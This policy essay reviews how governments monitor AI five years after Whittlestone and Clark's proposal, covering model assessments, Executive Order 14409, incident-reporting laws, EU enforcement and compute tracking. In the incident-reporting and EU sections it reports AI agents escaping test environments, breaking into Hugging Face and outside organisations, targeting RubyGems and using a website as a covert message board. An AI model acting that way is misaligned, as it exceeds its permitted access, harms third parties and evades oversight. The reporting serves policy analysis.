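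CAISI's next report covered GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that AISI also tested. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its work 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months. AISI also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which makes the four-month lag more credible. On a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building such attacks without a stated criminal purpose.

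The centre could download GLM-5.2 like anyone else and run it on its own servers, but it needed the American companies' help to test their models. For the capability tests, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task looks less capable than it is. An agency with only ordinary customer access would probably have underestimated the American lead.

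These reports serve the same purpose as the pilot on national competitiveness proposed in 2021, which would have used publications and technical results to compare countries and direct research funding. The centre instead compares finished models. This is quicker and more direct, but officials learn little from it about why one country is ahead or what to fund.

It is unclear how much the centre will continue to publish. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2026 that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the new executive order. The GLM-5.2 assessment still came out on 17 July, so the pause either was short or did not apply to Chinese models.

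### DualChem and outside contractors

Whittlestone and Clark advised that when governments use contractors, officials should set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools. The centre's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing systems for AI, is a good case for checking that advice. The two signed a joint research agreement in February 2025. In October 2026 Scale published the first result, DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

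Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

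The partnership follows the 2021 advice on objectives, since the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. It is less clear who controls the test. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot train on them, but the government is independent of Scale only if officials also have the questions and can run the test themselves. Otherwise, the government would depend on Scale for each of the many rounds of results that monitoring needs.

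Scale also has its own interests. It hopes to build similar tests in every field the government cares about, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. This doesn't suggest that the DualChem results are wrong. But when the contractor knows more about the test than the client does, a partnership like this can drift towards the industry-serving measurement that Whittlestone and Clark predicted.

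### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several departments 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold after consulting other officials. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer helps the government choose those partners. The order creates no licence requirement.

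According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days of access, and some in industry had asked for 14 days. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce.

The administration completed the framework for developers at the start of August. People briefed on it told reporters that it covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that it limits employees' access to a model during the review, requires detailed logs of who uses the model, and involves officials from several offices. Because the framework covers only closed models, it leaves models such as GLM-5.2 to NIST's centre and would not cover an American open-weight model.

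Officials have not published the White House framework for testing AI models. CBS News reported this on 10 September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner (2026) found the same on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the document on 1 September and describes the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, but they revealed very little, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November the government declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

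There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. Developers could train on published questions, which is why NIST hides its data in AITE. A cyber test may also contain unpatched flaws or show foreign governments what the NSA knows how to attack. These reasons do not justify hiding who reviews a model, which companies take part or how officials choose trusted partners. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) fear that companies that know the rules will get a head start on those that do not.

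The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert would catch a mistake. The Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Whittlestone and Clark had also named MITRE as an example of an outside body close enough to government to help with measurement. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors much of the centres' work, so the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the agency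 they were checking.

It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers may decline to take part, or that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. But it also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This gives other companies a strong reason to cooperate. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". If so, the government has acquired much of the power of a licensing authority without a law that defines or limits that power. Its influence extended abroad in September, when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from British testers.

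The classified tests cover much less than the monitoring proposed in 2021. In a 2026 commentary, the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation points out that the order leaves out AI in lending, hiring and health care, and cites NIST's findings on face recognition errors among Black Americans. NIST's centre also concentrates on security, so most of the harms to ordinary users that Whittlestone and Clark described fall outside both programmes.

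### Surprise and hurried rules

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that, without proper monitoring, some AI deployment would surprise policymakers, who would then make hurried and imprecise law. The origin of the executive order partly fits this prediction. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software flaws, became a major driver of the administration's discussions, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the alarm. The administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, then gave its agencies 60 days to design a system and left the order's central term undefined.

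The week after the signing, the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a publicly available Anthropic model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the ban "chaotic". The ban is better evidence of hurried rule-making than the order, which the White House had postponed in May and narrowed before signing. Alarm continued to shape the policy over the summer. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the administration announced the completed tests days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. However, the August deadline dated from June.

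The prediction applied only if governments failed to build monitoring. By 2026 the United States had a testing centre with access to unreleased models, but Mythos's capabilities still alarmed officials. AISI, which had tracked cyber capabilities for longer, also found that Mythos exceeded its forecasts. Monitoring gave both governments people who could judge the new model quickly, but little warning.

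## Monitoring by law and by official statistics

Five of the eight pilot projects that Whittlestone and Clark proposed concern matters that tests of frontier models don't cover: the harm AI systems do, how widely businesses adopt them, which tasks people use them for, who controls the inputs to AI development, and who is missing from the datasets. Lawmakers and statistical offices have since taken up several of these, and private organisations have taken up most of the rest.

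### Reports of harm

The pilot on harm used the AI Incident Database as its model. Members of the public send news reports to the database, and its editors decide which to accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed in 2023 that this method favours conspicuous failures over small faults that affect many people. The international incident monitor that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched in November 2023 has the same weakness. Its software searches news articles, so it misses harms that no journalist writes about.

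Newer laws oblige developers to report some incidents themselves:

| Scheme | Source of the data | Timing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mandatory reports from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | A clear threshold for a "serious" incident |
| SB 53, California | Mandatory reports from frontier developers | 15 days | Most everyday harm |
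| RAISE Act, New York | Mandatory reports from large frontier developers, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Most everyday harm |
| OECD monitor | Press accounts | Continuous | Whatever the press does not cover |

The two American laws focus on disasters. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a death after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A hiring program that rejects older applicants would not count as one, although biased software was a main concern of the 2021 paper. The EU plans to require reports from makers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, but has postponed those rules.

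Mandatory reporting also depends on what a company considers serious. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. But it sent no formal report about an episode in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed that episode in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI may therefore be reading the duty narrowly, and the law leaves room for that. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians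 and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and order a developer to reduce a risk. The office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. These powers apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an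 information request.

These powers go far beyond the customer-level access that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. They also exceed those of AISI, which needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

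So far the Commission has mostly asked developers for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* also describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers and the appointment of a lead scientific adviser for model testing. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, found the AI Office "very cooperative" before August and more demanding afterwards.

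The summer's incidents became the first difficult case under the AI Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, but it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The legal difficulty, as Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) explains, is that the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could treat them as failures of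 risk assessment, but Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far.

If the exemption covers tests inside a laboratory, the AI Office may have its weakest powers over a model when early warning would be most useful. The office's requests count as monitoring only if it repeats them and compares the answers. A single round of questions after a scandal is closer to the ad hoc inquiries that Whittlestone and Clark wanted to replace.

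National regulators enforce the AI Act for most AI products in their countries. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) points out that the Commission has also used older laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images made with X's Grok tool had spread on the platform. Deepfakes were among the problems that prompted the 2021 proposal.

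### Adoption and jobs

Governments have done more to measure AI adoption, because they could add questions to existing business surveys. The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) does so in its Business Insights and Conditions Survey, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collects figures from national surveys.

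| Collector | How often the survey runs | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Every two weeks | About 17% in late 2025 |
| ONS | Every two weeks, though not always with the AI question | 23% in September 2025 |
| Eurostat | Every year | 20% in 2025 |

These figures do not show that British firms are ahead of American ones. Eurostat counts only businesses with at least ten workers, while the American survey includes very small firms, which use AI less. The wording of the questions also affects the results. In the autumn of 2025, about 10% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. When the bureau asked instead about AI in any business function, the figure rose to about 17% within weeks, which would have looked like a sudden boom to an official who missed the change.

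Each series is more informative on its own. Eurostat's share of firms using AI was 8% in 2023 and 13.5% in 2024, and the ONS's was 9% in September 2023. Eurostat also breaks its results down by sector, as the pilot on adoption proposed. In 2024, nearly half of firms in information and communication used AI, compared with about 6% in construction. But the headline figure does not measure how much a firm uses AI. A company where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its customer service.

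The surveys provide even less information about jobs, the subject of the pilot on economic tasks. Eurostat asks firms about the broad purposes for which they use AI, such as marketing or administration, and the Census Bureau has asked in occasional supplements whether AI had taken over tasks from employees. No government appears to track AI use regularly at the level of individual tasks. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute said the ONS was well placed to monitor AI's effects on work, and noted that most existing studies contained only predictions of those effects.

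Anthropic does something close to the proposed pilot. Its Economic Index, first published in February 2025, uses software to sort millions of anonymised conversations with its Claude models into the tasks listed in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In the first edition, about 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and software development and writing were the most common uses. Anthropic has since repeated the analysis, so the index counts as monitoring in the 2021 paper's sense. Clark co-wrote the first edition.

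The index gives more detail than any business survey can, but only about Claude's users, who may do more programming than people who prefer other products. A conversation about a task does not prove that the person did it for work or used the answer. OpenAI's September 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations used different categories, so the two studies are hard to combine. A statistical office could solve much of this by asking every large developer for the same breakdown.

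### Computing power and other inputs

The United States briefly required developers to report their use of computing power, the input that interested Whittlestone and Clark most. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their security measures and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

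No federal duty has replaced it. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary review of finished models, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act use computing power mainly to decide which developers they cover. The EU comes closer, requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations, and to document the computing power it used. The Commission therefore learns about individual large models, but these rules do not give it a regular account of who holds how much of the world's computing power.

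Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, publishes the best-known estimates. When a developer discloses a model's size and training data, the calculation is simple. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If a developer keeps these figures secret, Epoch estimates how many chips the training used, how long they ran and how much of their capacity it used. From such estimates, it calculated about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4. The Ada Lovelace Institute praised Epoch's systematic comparison of hundreds of models. Early warning matters most for unreleased models, however, and the Institute warned that the method misses these and depends on developers'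 disclosures.

Even perfect reports would lose some of their value over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both the old American threshold and the European one. Officials could lower the thresholds, but they would then have to monitor many more developers.

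Governments could also track the chips themselves, which would come closer to answering the pilot's question about who controls the inputs. Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. This makes tracking feasible for now, though smuggling and sales to many small buyers are making it harder. Tracking would help much less once a dangerous model existed, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but a single small cluster can run it afterwards.

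### Datasets

The pilot on datasets has received the least official attention. No government seems to have surveyed the whole field and then funded new data to fill the gaps. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but this is more useful to copyright holders than to anyone checking whether the data leaves out a group of people. The British health service's AI Lab helped fund a narrower project, STANDING Together, which drew up recommendations on diversity in medical datasets.

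Volunteers have come closer to the original idea. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from many institutions, published an audit of nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets. They found that the relative representation of different languages and regions had barely improved since 2013. A government could have used such an audit to decide which datasets to fund, but the group has no budget to carry out this second half of the pilot itself.

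### Who filled the gap

As Whittlestone and Clark predicted, private bodies have filled much of the gap. The paper's warning about narrow commercial interests applies best to companies that measure their own products. Anthropic, for example, publishes the Economic Index, and in 2026 the Anthropic Institute published a piece by Clark and Favaro on AI systems that build AI. Anthropic knows things about this subject that no outsider does, but it chooses which of them to publish and can stop publishing at any time.

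The prediction fits the non-profits less well. METR, a research organisation in California, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete and published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to their models. Its work is unlikely to help companies sell their products. But METR still depends on companies for access to unreleased systems, so a developer can limit what METR learns.

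Epoch is an example of how the two kinds of funding can mix. OpenAI paid it to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know this until Epoch disclosed the arrangement around the start of 2025. The episode shows why a measurement body needs to disclose its funders before it publishes results about them. It does not discredit Epoch's estimates of computing power, which anyone can check against its published sources.

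Private monitoring also may not last. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2023 that some private monitors had stopped and that others relied on volunteers or small organisations with no guaranteed future. One of its examples was an index of computing clusters that two investors updated irregularly. One of them, Ian Hogarth, was by then leading the British government's taskforce.

The prediction was therefore right about who would do much of the measuring, but only partly right about their motives. It was least accurate on AI adoption, where official surveys are the main source of data. Statistical offices already had the respondents and staff for these surveys, while counting incidents or training runs required new powers.

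### Gaps that remain

In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute identified several gaps that it thought the British government could fill. Developers did not systematically report the computing power or training data used for their models, there was no national repository of harms, and nobody had to warn the government about a large training run. The institute suggested collecting data on computing power from financial reports, import duties and export controls, and asking cloud companies to obtain documents from customers who train models. It also wanted a central body with direct links to developers, so that regulators would not each have to examine the same general-purpose model.

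AISI has largely closed the last of these gaps, though it is not a regulator. The others are mostly open in Britain. EU law sets duties on computing power, training data and incidents, but the resulting reports go to Brussels. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank where Whittlestone worked, was still calling for a British incident reporting system. A national repository would have been the cheapest of the institute's pilots, since regulators already receive some reports that the press never sees.

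In a paper published in August 2026, five years after the original proposal, Barnett still listed tracking AI capabilities among the things governments needed to do. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of the most dangerous AI, and he wants governments to keep the option of restraining it. He asks for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. He says governments could go further and place permanent inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, and that they should also follow progress in other countries.

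Barnett's request was still relevant even though British and American officials were already testing frontier models by then, because those tests depended on developers' agreement and concentrated on models close to release. He is most concerned about systems that can automate AI research, which a company could use internally for months before selling them. Customer access or a test shortly before release would reveal such a system too late.

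He concedes that better reporting would not settle when to act. Benchmarks often miss important abilities, scores are hard to translate into levels of risk, and nobody knows which capability would mark a point of no return. He concludes that governments should act early without waiting for a clear signal. Officials who accept that argument would need measurements mainly to enforce limits they had already chosen, whereas Whittlestone and Clark wanted measurements to help officials decide whether limits were necessary.
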